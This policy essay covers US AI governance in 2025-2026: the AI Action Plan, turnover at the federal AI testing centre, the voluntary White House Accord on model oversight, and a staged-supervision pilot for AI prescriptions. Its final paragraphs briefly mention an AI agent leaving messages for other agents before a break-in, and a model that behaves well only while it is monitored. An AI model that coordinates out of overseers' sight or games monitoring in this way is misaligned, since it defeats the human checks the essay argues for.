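Dean Ball was a policy researcher and a prominent critic of SB-1047, California's AI safety bill. He joined the White House science office in April 2025 and became the main staff author of America's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July. As a political appointee, he was supposed to advance the president's view.

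The plan is openly accelerationist. It calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", and its measures include removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and promoting models that anyone can download. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes the three orders Trump issued with it. They fast-tracked data centres, set up a programme to export American AI, and required federal agencies to buy only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral.

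But the plan also includes much that a conditional accelerationist would want. It calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026) notes that many recommendations from an earlier congressional report match the plan, including better ways to evaluate AI. Ball's case suggests that an accelerationist can include safety measures in a programme to speed up AI, and may find this easier than someone known for worrying about AI would, because colleagues don't suspect a hidden plan to stop development.

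Ball left in August 2025, after four months. He then proposed a federal law that would override state AI laws but make the largest developers publish their safety plans. In early 2026, he publicly condemned the Pentagon's move to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which suggests he had not only wanted to please the administration.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser at the White House, came from Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders later paid for much of Leading the Future. When Trump chose him in December 2024, the loudest objections were about immigration, because Krishnan had argued for removing per-country limits on green cards. In office he promoted exports of American AI and suggested measuring the AI race by market share, meaning the share of global AI use running on American models and chips.

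That is a sensible way to measure commercial success, but it can't detect carelessness. A company that skips its safety tests and releases early may well gain market share.

In August 2025, when many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, Krishnan posted that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and had now effectively been proved wrong. One disappointing model couldn't prove that, and a year later the head of Anthropic was asking for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research. An adviser is entitled to make forecasts, even ones that turn out to be wrong, but if he treats one weak release as proof that AGI isn't close, he should be just as ready to change his mind after a strong one.

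### The testing centre

Christiano's old institute has been renamed twice. The Trump administration first changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this as a shift of emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. In autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

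Its leaders changed even faster. In April 2026 the centre hired a director, Collin Burns, who was gone within a week. The Ukrainian site InternetUA relays a Washington Post report that officials forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was fighting (Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). If so, they judged him by his former employer before he could do anything in office. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest would have been to keep Burns out of Anthropic's cases for a year. That would have been a real handicap for the head of a centre that tests a handful of companies, but the agency could have foreseen it before hiring him.

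His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. White House officials had expected to carry out the Action Plan within six to twelve months, but at the end of the twelfth month, the centre that was supposed to do much of the plan's testing had no permanent director.

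CAISI wasn't central to the government's most forceful decision about AI either. The administration mostly trusted companies to police themselves, but in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its best models, a more abrupt intervention than any by Hogarth or Christiano. The department relented when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. Сизов notes that CAISI wasn't prominent in the dispute, and that the White House left it off the list of agencies in a new cybersecurity programme in July.

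In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. By then the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress had been asking why since August.

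Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and not much more than Leading the Future spent opposing one candidate in New York.

The informal arrangement is worrying because it makes responsibility hard to trace. When an adviser formally overrules a test result, a congressional committee can request the order and question whoever signed it. If someone instead phones to suggest that a report needs more work, there may be no record to request. A tester in that position can still act impartially by recording the result and the date before anyone outside the team sees it, but this won't inform the public if the centre doesn't publish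 the result.

### The White House Accord

Trump's view limits what his appointees can do. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). He later signed a version that made the review voluntary.

After the summer's incidents he still preferred persuasion. On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

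1. Companies monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The design resembles the way publicly traded American companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee that supervises both. A few days after the signing, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to lead a new AI task force. Clayton used to chair the agency that regulates publicly traded companies. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is also meant to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious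 organisations.

The Accord creates no legal requirements, which are what give financial auditing its force. After Enron collapsed, Congress made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts and created a body to inspect auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves, which Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*, calls the administration's usual defence.

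The task force did become more demanding. It started work in October on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed dates with the companies. By 31 December each has to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by the same day.

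These dates improve on the September text, which had none. An outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire one in December, release two new models in the spring and receive its first audit in the summer, without missing a deadline. To work as a condition for moving fast, the Accord would have to require an audit before each major release and set a consequence for failing it. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law, and officials who want AI to advance quickly have good reason to start drafting that law before they have to write it in response to the next incident.

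### Prescriptions in stages

Regulators can move quickly without being careless by letting people use a product early and supervising it closely at first. Utah lets an AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. A state could also run a pilot in which an AI system writes new prescriptions for acne treatment without a doctor's visit.

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

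The state lets the system be used before anyone has proved it safe, but supervises its use instead of simply trusting the company. Supervision is heaviest when officials know least. It is also a small burden, so leaving it out would be careless by the negligence test. Because the state chooses the stages in advance, officials would supervise the hundredth patient in the same way whether they love AI or distrust it.

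How much the early stages can reveal depends on how often the AI goes wrong. If a physician recognises every mistake, the chances of seeing at least one are:

| How often the AI makes a given mistake | Within the first 100 patients | Within the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 patients | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The pilot is therefore very good at catching common mistakes, such as choosing too strong a cream for sensitive skin. If 500 patients pass without a serious mistake, officials can be fairly confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 0.6 percent.

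The weekly sample can catch mistakes that start later, for example after a software update. Suppose the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, a physician checks 50 of them, and an update causes a mistake in one case in 200. The physician has a 22 percent chance of seeing the mistake in the first week and a 92 percent chance within ten weeks. By then about 50 people have had the wrong treatment. Most of them can stop using the cream and recover.

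Some harms would escape all three stages. A physician who reads the same record as the AI can't see what the patient left out, such as a pregnancy. If the list includes antibiotic creams, wide use could help bacteria become resistant, even though each prescription might look reasonable. A physician who has approved 99 good prescriptions may not check the next one carefully.

Staging works poorly for the harms that worry cautious people most. To be equally confident that a harm happens less than once in 100,000 uses, officials would need to see about 300,000 uses without it, which would take nearly six years at 1,000 a week. They could find out sooner with acne cream by accepting a few injuries, but with a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the first clear failure could be the disaster itself, leaving no later stage in which to apply the lesson.

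A record without disasters is also weak evidence about rare ones. If a frontier model carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe each year, it would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without one. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 99.9 percent. Ten safe years would barely help a regulator tell which risk the model carried.

Regulators can do better by counting near misses, which are more common than disasters. OpenAI's staff saw an agent leaving messages for other agents weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Before a staged release of a frontier model, a regulator could set a limit on events like that, then require the developer to report every one and allow wider access only while the count stays below the limit. This would work for dangers that cause small failures first, but much less well for a model capable enough to notice the monitoring and behave well until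 the monitoring ends.
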